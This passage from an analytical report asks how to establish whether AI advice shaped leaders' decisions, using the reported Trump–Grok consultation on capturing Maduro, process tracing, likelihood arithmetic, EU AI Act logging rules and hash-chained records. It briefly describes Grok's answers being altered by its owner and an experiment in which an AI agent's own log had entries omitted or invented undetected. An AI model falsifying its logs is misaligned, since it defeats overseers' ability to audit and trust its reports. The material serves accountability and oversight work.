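No second witness has publicly confirmed the exchange. A follow-up article on 30 October, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026), still attributes the account to one official who was present. The many other news reports repeat TIME's account, so they do not make it more likely that the exchange happened.

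Accounts of Trump's admiration for Grok also differ. TIME attributed the report of it to more than one official, and Antena 3 to the same source as the rest of the story. According to Truthout, the answer itself impressed Trump, whereas the other accounts say he admired Grok after the capture. The timing matters because praise that Trump gave only after the celebrations can't have been a reason for ordering the operation.

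### When the planning began

The operation was well under way before December. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) reports that a small CIA team began tracking Maduro's movements and habits in Venezuela in August 2025. Special forces rehearsed on a replica of his compound built in Kentucky, according to The Washington Times (2026). The aircraft carrier USS Gerald Ford and its escorts arrived in the region in mid-November, the largest addition to a military build-up that had lasted several months by the time of the raid, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

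General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that "in early December, our force was set pending a series of aligned events". The force then waited through Christmas and New Year for the right conditions and the president's order. The Washington Examiner's *‘Razin’ Caine spills details on Maduro capture in Venezuela attack* paraphrases him as saying the operation was "cleared" by early December. That word suggests Trump had already approved it, but Caine said only that the force was ready.

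Reports differ on when Trump approved the raid. RNZ (2026) puts the approval in the days before Christmas. Reuters' sources put it four days before the raid, according to Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces*. Both may be right if Trump approved the operation in principle and later confirmed it. Between those dates, about a week before the raid, he spoke to Maduro, who refused to step down.

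These accounts are less independent than they look. Three of the outlets were reporting Caine's remarks. Axios and Reuters each cite one unnamed source about the CIA team in Venezuela, and both versions include the phrase "pattern of life that made grabbing him seamless", so the same person probably briefed both. Reuters' two other sources about the CIA described an informant close to Maduro, not the team.

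Grok can't have been the first to suggest capturing Maduro, because the CIA team had started planning about four months before the meeting. Trump's question, as reported, also started from the capture. But the planning doesn't prove that he had made up his mind. RNZ reports that he had at times voiced misgivings about unintended consequences and the risk of a prolonged war. A forecast that Venezuelans would celebrate could have eased such worries if he received it before approving the operation. If he received it afterwards, it could at most have made him less likely to call the operation off.

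The date of the meeting is therefore the most useful missing fact. An investigator could look for it in White House entry records, the president's diary and the flight records of Musk's aircraft. Evidence in the case of a US soldier charged with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal might also show what people inside the operation knew and when.

### A forecast is not a recommendation

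Grok reportedly predicted how the public would react to a capture but, by TIME's account, did not advise Trump to order one. A president can believe that people would celebrate and still decide against a raid because it would be illegal, kill too many people or leave nobody fit to govern. The forecast was AI advice in the sense that it was relevant to the decision, but it addressed only one of many considerations.

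Trump could also have heard this forecast from almost anyone. Maduro's unpopularity was well known, and "many Venezuelans" could be celebrating even if most were not. If Trump's own advisers had told him the same thing, Grok's answer may have changed nothing. The celebrations show that Grok was right about the first reaction, but they aren't evidence that its answer influenced the order.

Trump gave a different reason in public, describing the raid as a way to bring an "outlaw dictator" to justice (transcript published by Senate Democrats, 2026). A leader's public reason may not be the real one, but an investigator would need evidence to conclude that the real reason was different.

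The public evidence that Trump consulted Grok about Venezuela consists of one anonymous account, and no public evidence shows that Grok's answer contributed to his decision. The news agency AFP, in The Korea Times, also found no public evidence that the answer decided the matter, and IBTimes UK relays a similar caution from Euronews.

### The letter of 28 October and the replies

Raskin and Garcia begin their letter by asking whether Trump had "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok. On the next page, they state as fact that he consulted Grok, but not Congress, about the military deployment. They cite only the articles in TIME and TechCrunch for the consultation, so the letter is not independent evidence of it.

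The letter, which House Judiciary Committee Democrats published, accuses Trump of bypassing Congress's power to declare war, bringing an error-prone technology into foreign policy, and discussing a secret operation with a chatbot belonging to Musk, who has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. These complaints could be justified even if Grok's answer had no effect on Trump.

The third complaint is that whoever controls a chatbot can use it to influence a president. The letter cites an episode in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler after Musk had it changed to be less "politically correct". This shows that Grok's owner can change its answers, but not that he changed the one about Venezuela. An investigator would need the hidden instructions that Grok was running on in December 2025. Musk was also present, and could have influenced Trump by suggesting the questions or commenting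 on the answers.

Answers to some of the letter's requests could explain why no log has appeared, even if the White House never disclosed what Trump asked. MeriTalk reports that Raskin and Garcia asked whether the White House keeps records of chats on commercial platforms outside its own systems, whether vendors can retain them, and whether staff have previously failed to preserve official records. If the White House replied that it keeps no records of such chats, that would suggest it never recorded the exchange, rather than that it is withholding the log.

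The White House has not publicly confirmed or denied the exchange. TIME's original report included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. In reply to the letter, an official said the White House preserves all required records, according to The Daily Beast. This statement fits all four reasons for a missing log, because it doesn't show whether there was anything to preserve.

The letter asked for a briefing by 11 November, but by early December there was no public report that one had taken place. On 18 November, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, rejected the Democrats' recent letters as attempts to "harass and aggrandize". He said officials did not have to comply because the Democrats would not hold power until January (Gooding, 2026, *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight*). Gooding does not mention the chatbot letter, so it's unclear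 whether Scharf had it in mind.

The Democrats will have subpoena power from 3 January 2027, but they may not use it on this question first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what lawmakers have said about the technology investigations they plan. Its entries from 23 November to 1 December don't mention Grok. They do include a letter, signed by Raskin and Garcia, asking Trump what he knew about the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia.

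### Process tracing

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events. The researcher sets out the steps by which a cause would have led to the outcome, then looks for the evidence each step should have left. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) names tests that differ in how much they can prove.

A *hoop test* is a test that a claim must pass if it is true. If AI advice contributed to an order, the leader or someone who influenced the leader must have received it before the order. A claim that fails this test is ruled out, but passing is only weak support because leaders receive a lot of advice that they ignore. Suppose evidence that the advice was received would turn up 95% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Finding that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about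 1.6. Not finding it has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 1/8.

*Smoking-gun* evidence nearly proves a claim, but its absence barely weakens it. An example is a leader's message to an aide saying, "I was against this until I read the AI's answer." Few leaders write such things even when they are true. If the chance of finding the message were 20% when the claim was true and 1% when it was false, finding it would give a likelihood ratio of 20. Not finding it would give a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.8.

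A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is only slightly more or less probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Several pieces of such evidence can add up to a stronger case, but only if they are independent.

The table applies these tests to the claim that Grok's answer contributed to Trump's order:

| Evidence | Test | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump received the answer before he gave the order | Hoop | Unsettled, because one official reports the exchange and nobody has published its date |
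| He could still have decided against the operation | Hoop | Passed if the meeting came before his approval, since the force was waiting for his order |
| The answer bore on something he was weighing | Hoop | Passed if his reported misgivings included how Venezuelans would react |
| A log, note or message from the time gives the answer as a reason | Smoking gun | None |
| He dropped an objection immediately after the exchange | Smoking gun | None |
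| He later admired Grok | Straw in favour | Reported by unnamed officials |
| The plans were far advanced | Straw against | Well supported |
| The White House has not released a log | Very weak straw in favour | True, but it would probably refuse either way |

If the claim were that Grok gave Trump the idea, it would fail a hoop test because the plans were already advanced, whereas here those plans are only straw-in-the-wind evidence. A claim that Grok's answer was decisive would have to pass another hoop test, that Trump would probably have refused without it. His reported misgivings are consistent with that but don't come close to showing it.

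### The arithmetic for an invented leader

The following figures concern an invented prime minister, because nobody has the data to put a probability on Trump's case. She orders her navy to blockade a neighbour's port. An insider tells a newspaper that she asked an AI system about the blockade beforehand. The navy had been preparing for months, she later praised the system in a speech, and her office has produced no log. An inquiry is trying to establish whether the AI advice contributed to her order.

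From her past decisions, the inquiry starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. It then estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if the advice contributed and if it did not:

| Evidence | If the advice contributed | If it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider reports a consultation | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 15.1% |
| The plans were far advanced | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 5.6% |
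| She later praised the AI system | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 7.7% |
| Her office has produced no log | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 8.5% |

Multiplying the starting odds by all four ratios gives the final odds:

(1 ÷ 9) × 1.6 × (1 ÷ 3) × 1.4 × 1.125 = 0.093

Odds of 0.093 to 1 are a probability of about 8.5%, slightly lower than the starting probability. Three of the four items favour the claim, but the advanced plans outweigh them, giving a combined ratio of 0.84. With even starting odds, the same evidence would give a probability of 46%.

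One dated log could matter more than all of this. Suppose the inquiry obtains the provider's copy. At 14:10, the prime minister writes that she is about to cancel the blockade because she fears a long war. The AI system replies that the neighbour would probably give way within days, and at 14:40 she signs the order. The inquiry estimates that it would find such a log 20% of the time if the advice contributed and 0.5% of the time if it did not, which makes the log 40 times as likely if the advice contributed.

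The ratio for the missing log no longer applies. The insider's report should also be left out, because it only suggested that she had consulted the system, which the log now proves. The new odds are (1 ÷ 9) × (1 ÷ 3) × 1.4 × 40 = 2.07, a probability of about 67%. If the log instead showed that her only consultation took place the day after she signed, the claim would fail a hoop test and be ruled out regardless of the other evidence.

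The calculation multiplies the ratios as if the items were independent, and they may not be. If the prime minister's praise is known only from the same insider, it may add almost nothing, and without its ratio the probability is about 6%. If five newspapers repeated the insider's account and the inquiry treated each as a new witness, it would multiply by 1.6 five times instead of once and get 38%. Evidence against the claim can also be counted twice. If two articles about the navy's preparations came from the same briefing by an admiral, counting both would cut the probability from 8.5% to 3%.

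To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the inquiry should ask how probable each new item is given the items it has already counted. A second newspaper will probably repeat a sensational story whether or not it is true, so its report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds little evidence.

### When a missing record counts against its holder

A court draws an adverse inference when it assumes that evidence a party destroyed or withheld would have hurt that party's case. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the setting.

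US federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party had a duty to keep the data, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and meant to deprive the other side of it. The data must also be impossible to restore or replace.

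English courts can also draw an inference when a witness who should be able to answer stays silent or does not appear. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that this requires some other evidence on the point, and that a good explanation for the silence can prevent the inference. The same limits make sense for an inquiry into AI advice, because otherwise anyone could accuse a leader of following a chatbot and treat the lack of a reply as proof.

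How much a missing log proves depends on why it is missing. If a provider erases every user's temporary chats after 30 days, a damaging chat is as likely to disappear as a harmless one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If an office refuses every request for its logs, another refusal is almost no evidence that the chat was damaging. A targeted deletion is stronger evidence. Suppose an aide deletes a single chat the day after being ordered to preserve it. If the inquiry thinks that 30% of aides would do this with a damaging chat and 2% with a harmless one, the likelihood ratio is 15.

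Even that ratio supports only the claim that the chat was damaging, and it may have been damaging for some reason other than showing that the advice influenced the decision. The aide may have entered secret plans into a commercial product, or the leader may have asked something embarrassing. The inquiry has to estimate separately how likely a damaging chat is to show such influence.

So far, there is little basis for an adverse inference against the White House. Nobody has shown that it ever held a log of the chat, and it may not have had one if the chat was on Musk's account. xAI's routine deletion may also have erased the chat before most people had any reason to ask for it. Presidents of both parties refuse to discuss confidential conversations, and Scharf rejected the Democrats' letters as a group, not only the questions about AI.

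Refusing a House subpoena after 3 January would be somewhat stronger evidence, because Scharf could no longer argue that the Democrats lack power. But the White House might refuse whatever the log contained, to protect the confidentiality of presidential advice. Proof that someone had deleted the chat after receiving the October letter would be much stronger evidence.

### The tariff formula: resemblance without a record

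In another case, people inferred that the US government had used a chatbot because its policy looked like a chatbot's answer. On 2 April 2025, Trump announced what he called reciprocal tariffs on most of the world. The journalist James Surowiecki noticed that the rates were based on trade deficits, not on other countries' tariffs. Each country's rate was the US goods deficit with that country divided by US imports from it, then halved, with a minimum of 10%. For Indonesia, a deficit of $17.9 billion divided by imports of $28 billion is 64%, and the tariff was 32%.

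Social media users soon found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok suggested much the same calculation when asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits. Some concluded that the administration had taken its policy from a chatbot.

White House officials said that the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists, had calculated the figures. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, rejected Surowiecki's explanation and pointed to the official formula, which gives the rate before halving:

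rate = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

Here ε measures how strongly demand for imports responds to their price, and φ is the share of a tariff that feeds through into import prices. The government set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, which multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the one Surowiecki had worked out. When a CBS interviewer asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether officials had used AI to generate the list of tariffs, he said no. His denial is weak evidence unless he knew how the staff had done the work.

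The resemblance is weak evidence too. Dividing a deficit by imports is one of the simplest ways to turn it into a percentage, so an economist in a hurry could easily have chosen that method without a chatbot. The Washington Post reported that the method resembled one that Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during the first Trump administration. Some of the users' prompts mentioned the trade deficit and the 10% minimum, which made a match more likely. The users also ran their tests after the announcement, when a chatbot with web search could have found the official method.

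The value of φ, 0.25, would make a better test because it is unusual. Alberto Cavallo, an economist whose research the government cited, said his findings pointed to a figure close to 1, which would have made the tariffs about a quarter of the size. An investigator could run neutral prompts on model versions from March 2025 and count how often 0.25 appeared in the answers. If it appeared often and independent economists almost never suggested it, that would be real evidence that a chatbot supplied the number. The chatbot answers that users posted matched only the simple ratio, so they show that a chatbot could have produced the formula but don't show that anyone in the government consulted one.

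## Keeping records that can answer the question later

Much of the uncertainty about Grok and Venezuela would disappear if someone had written down when the conversation took place, what Grok answered, what Trump was inclined to do before he asked and what he thought afterwards. A chat log would normally supply only the first two. To judge the influence of AI advice later, an office has to record the decision as well as the chat.

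### What a decision record contains

The record begins with the leader's view before seeing the AI system's advice, which inquiries usually lack. One sentence is enough if it gives the preferred option, how sure the leader is and the time. The leader should state their view again after reading the output and before anyone else gives advice. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the AI system or the next adviser changed the leader's view.

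The rest of the record covers the full exchange, the model version and its hidden instructions, who saw the output, what other advice the leader received, the decision, and the reasons the leader gave at the time. Bryson already does a small part of this when she shows an AI-generated image in a talk, by putting the prompt and the name of the system on the slide. She thinks leaders should do the same. The audience can then see where the material came from, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

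A conference paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, times and model versions miss many serious failures because those failures arise from confusion about who should check the output or make the decision. It proposes also logging each time authority passes from one party to another, each human check, and who is responsible for the final decision.

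The entry below is invented. A provincial governor has to decide whether to evacuate a riverside town of 8,000 people during heavy rain, and her office has an AI system that forecasts floods.

| Field | Entry | Question that a bare chat log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 18:00. Evacuate tonight, evacuate at dawn or stay put | Did the AI system leave out an option? |
| View before the advice | 18:10. "Evacuate tonight. About 70% sure." | Was there anything for the advice to change? |
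| Exchange | 18:20–18:31. Four prompts and five answers, one of them regenerated, and two files of rainfall data. The system forecasts a peak 40 cm below the top of the flood wall and advises waiting until dawn | Is the log complete, and what information did the model have? |
| Model | Version, hidden instructions, stored memories and settings | Can anyone replay the exchange? |
| Who saw the output | The governor read the last answer. The fire chief heard a summary at 18:40. The hydrologist saw nothing | Were the other advisers independent of the AI system? |
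| View after the output | 18:35. "Wait until dawn. About 60% sure." | Did she change her mind before or after hearing from people? |
| Checks | An aide compared the rainfall with the weather service's figures. Nobody checked the height of the wall | Did anyone test the answer? |
| Other advice | 18:50. The hydrologist advises waiting. 18:55. The fire chief advises evacuating now | Could something else explain the decision? |
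| Decision | 19:05. Evacuate at dawn, with buses on standby | What did she decide, and when? |
| Reasons at the time | "We have nearly half a metre to spare, and people could die on the roads in the dark." | Which considerations did she think mattered? |

An investigator with only the chat log would learn that the system advised waiting. The full entry shows that the governor changed her mind within minutes of reading the answer, before any human adviser had spoken, and that she later gave the forecast as a reason. The advice very likely contributed to her decision, but it may not have been decisive, because the hydrologist independently recommended waiting and might have persuaded her anyway.

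### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most of these are safety components in products such as medical devices, or systems intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, policing, border control and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system once on the market and supervise its everyday operation. These purposes do not include explaining how a particular decision came about.

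The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) finds no such minimum for other high-risk systems, and the official text supports that reading. However, *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes compliance-checking software, treats the operator's identity, the input and the output as mandatory in logs more generally.

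Technical standards may fill the gap, but Mahale notes that the Commission's request for a logging standard specifies it in just 32 words, which refer back to Article 12. The draft European standard was still awaiting approval in late September 2026.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months is short for an inquiry into a leader's decision. TIME reported the Grok conversation about ten months after it took place, when a log kept only for the minimum period would no longer exist.

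Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (European Commission, *Article 26*).

These duties do not guarantee evidence that anyone exercised judgement. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a log can satisfy the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. An organisational chart isn't enough either, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should trigger an intervention and where to escalate a problem.

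*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed software to trace its AI system's inputs and outputs. The logs identified only the customer organisation, not the person overseeing the result. Adding names would have required changes to the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy. An investigator with those logs could establish what the AI system produced but not who read it.

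None of these logging and oversight duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the standards and guidelines were still unfinished.

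Since August 2026, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that affect them. Mahale calculates that, because of the delay, deployers will owe these explanations for about sixteen months without any duty under the Act to have kept the logs that could support them.

The logging rules will not cover most consultations by leaders, even after 2027. Krafton's chief executive used a general chatbot in a contract dispute, which isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The rules also would not cover a minister who asks the same chatbot for a second opinion on the budget.

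### Military systems

The Act also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the defence exclusion partly by the special nature of defence policy, which is subject to international law. The word "exclusively" makes it debatable whether the exclusion covers a system shared by police and intelligence services. Verfassungsblog, a legal website, notes that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

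No treaty requires armed forces to log the advice of decision-support systems. The United States launched a non-binding declaration in 2023 in which states agreed that their own defence staff should be able to audit the documentation of military AI. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed another set of non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

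The US defence authorisation act for 2026 goes further because it is law. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), it includes provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems. Assessing a system before use is valuable, but it can't show what an officer saw on a particular day.

The Minab strike suggests what a military logging rule should cover. For each target, the system could record the age of the intelligence, any warning attached to it, whether that warning appeared on the officer's screen, and which images the officer opened and for how long. Software can capture this automatically, which matters when officers approve hundreds of targets in a day and have no time to write down their reasons. Commanders could then write a fuller entry for the whole target list.

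### Making alterations visible

A record is useful only if nobody can change it undetected. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry's own text and the previous entry's hash. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) explains that an organisation can keep such a chain itself, without a public blockchain.

Real hash functions are too complicated to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. It numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adds up the numbers for the letters in the entry, adds seven times the previous hash and keeps the last three digits. For the governor's record, the first hash is 78. The second is (7 × 78) + 53 = 599, and the third is (7 × 599) + 53 = 4,246, which becomes 246.

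| Entry | Text | Sum of letters | Original hash | Hash if entry 1 becomes "WAIT" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. View before the advice | EVACUATE | 78 | 078 | 053 |
| 2. The AI system's advice | WAIT | 53 | 599 | 424 |
| 3. Decision | WAIT | 53 | 246 | 021 |

Suppose the town floods and an aide changes the first entry to "WAIT", so that the governor seems to have held that view all along. The text now gives a hash of 053, which doesn't match the stored 078. If the aide replaces that hash too, the second entry no longer matches. The aide therefore has to recalculate every later hash, after which the chain looks consistent.

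Storing the final hash with an independent body defeats this last trick. If the office sent the hash, 246, to an archive or court on the evening of the decision, the new value of 021 won't match it. The archive doesn't need to see the text. With a real hash function, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, although someone could guess a one-word entry by trying likely words. Adding a long random string to each entry before hashing prevents this.

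A hash chain can't reveal a consultation that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an experiment in which researchers left out or invented 28 entries in a log that an AI agent's own software kept. Checking the hash chain caught none of them, while a separate log outside that software exposed all 28. Zhao therefore recommends a second record, written by someone the organisation under examination doesn't control. For a leader's office, another department could run a network gateway that logs exchanges with the AI provider. If the gateway recorded four exchanges and the office's log has three, the investigator knows something is missing.

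Technical standards for such records are at an early stage. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, for hash-chained records of AI agents' actions. The draft also relates these records to Article 12 of the AI Act.

### Keeping the model

Replaying a consultation requires the prompt, the hidden instructions and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That keeps replay possible, but it doesn't give an investigator the right to run the models. A government could make access a condition of its contracts, or have a trusted custodian hold a copy of the weights. An office that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep the files itself.

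Even with the right model, an answer is difficult to reproduce exactly. Language models choose words partly at random, so the record should include the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. But providers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the calculations and therefore the answer. Mahale considers batching, rather than the seed, the limiting factor in replay.

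Decision-support systems often work in several steps, such as retrieving records, summarising them and ranking targets, and an investigator may want to know which step led to the recommendation. Mahale tried to identify that step in an artificial four-step system by changing one step and rerunning the later ones. When the rerun used fresh random numbers, a step that had no effect scored exactly the same as the most important one, because the rerun changed the important step too. When the rerun used the original random numbers, the irrelevant steps correctly scored zero, but the most important step also scored zero in about one run in ten, when a later step reversed its result and the two effects cancelled out. The record should therefore include each step's output and the random numbers used to produce it. Even with such a record, a score of zero does not prove that a step was unimportant.

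An independent custodian could instead run the replay within days of a major decision, while the model is still in service, by submitting the original prompt 100 times and sealing the answers. This would cost less than preserving the model for decades, but an investigator couldn't later test a differently worded prompt.

### Objections to mandatory records

Leaders who don't want a record can avoid one by using a private phone, talking to a voice assistant at home, or running a model on their own computer, where, as *Right to History* (2026) notes, no provider controls the log. The humanities-grants case shows the risk, because the two DOGE employees exchanged Signal messages that the app deleted automatically.

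The best response is to tie the record-keeping duty to the decision instead of the device. A leader who consults any AI system about an official decision would have to enter the exchange, or an account of a spoken one, in the official record within a fixed time. The rule wouldn't stop someone determined to hide a consultation, but it would make failing to record one a breach of duty. Providing an approved system that works as well as the commercial ones would also remove an innocent reason for using unapproved ones. Raskin and Garcia asked the White House what controls it has for logging, auditing and monitoring employees' use of chatbots, according to MeriTalk. The answer would help show whether the White House could detect unrecorded consultations.

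Others fear that records will make people less candid. A governor may hesitate to write "70% sure" if a hostile lawyer could later read it aloud, and *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signed entries can expose people to coercion. The US Federal Reserve offers some evidence. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the meetings before and after, and found that less experienced members came better prepared but took less part in open discussion. The researchers thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm.

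That experience suggests that recording makes people less candid, though not enough to make the records useless. Sealing the entries for several years, unless a court or inquiry needs them, should reduce this effect. But the central bankers were discussing interest rates with one another. A leader alone with a chatbot may be used to much more privacy, and so may hold back more.

A log of secret consultations is also an obvious target for spies. In 2024, US officials found that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies, reportedly including the systems that investigators use for court-ordered wiretaps. An office can limit the damage by keeping the text on a secret network, splitting the decryption key between two institutions and sending only hashes outside. Zhao also recommends that the second record contain only what the check requires. If the leader used a commercial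 chatbot, an outside company had already received the secret, so the office's own copy adds less risk than the consultation did.

The hardest objection to answer is that people will write records for show. If a form asks officers to confirm that they assessed the AI output critically, they will soon tick the box without thinking. As Zhao notes, a logged confirmation doesn't show what the person understood.

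Specific entries are harder to fake because other records may contradict them. An officer may claim to have studied a satellite image, but the system's log may show that it was open for two seconds. Even a self-serving entry commits its author to one version of events before anyone knows the outcome. The governor could write "evacuate" before every consultation to make herself look cautious. One entry wouldn't reveal this, but thirty might, if she nearly always wrote down the cautious option but rarely went on to choose it. The same pattern would appear if the AI system really kept changing her mind, so the investigator would still have to ask her colleagues what she had told them beforehand.
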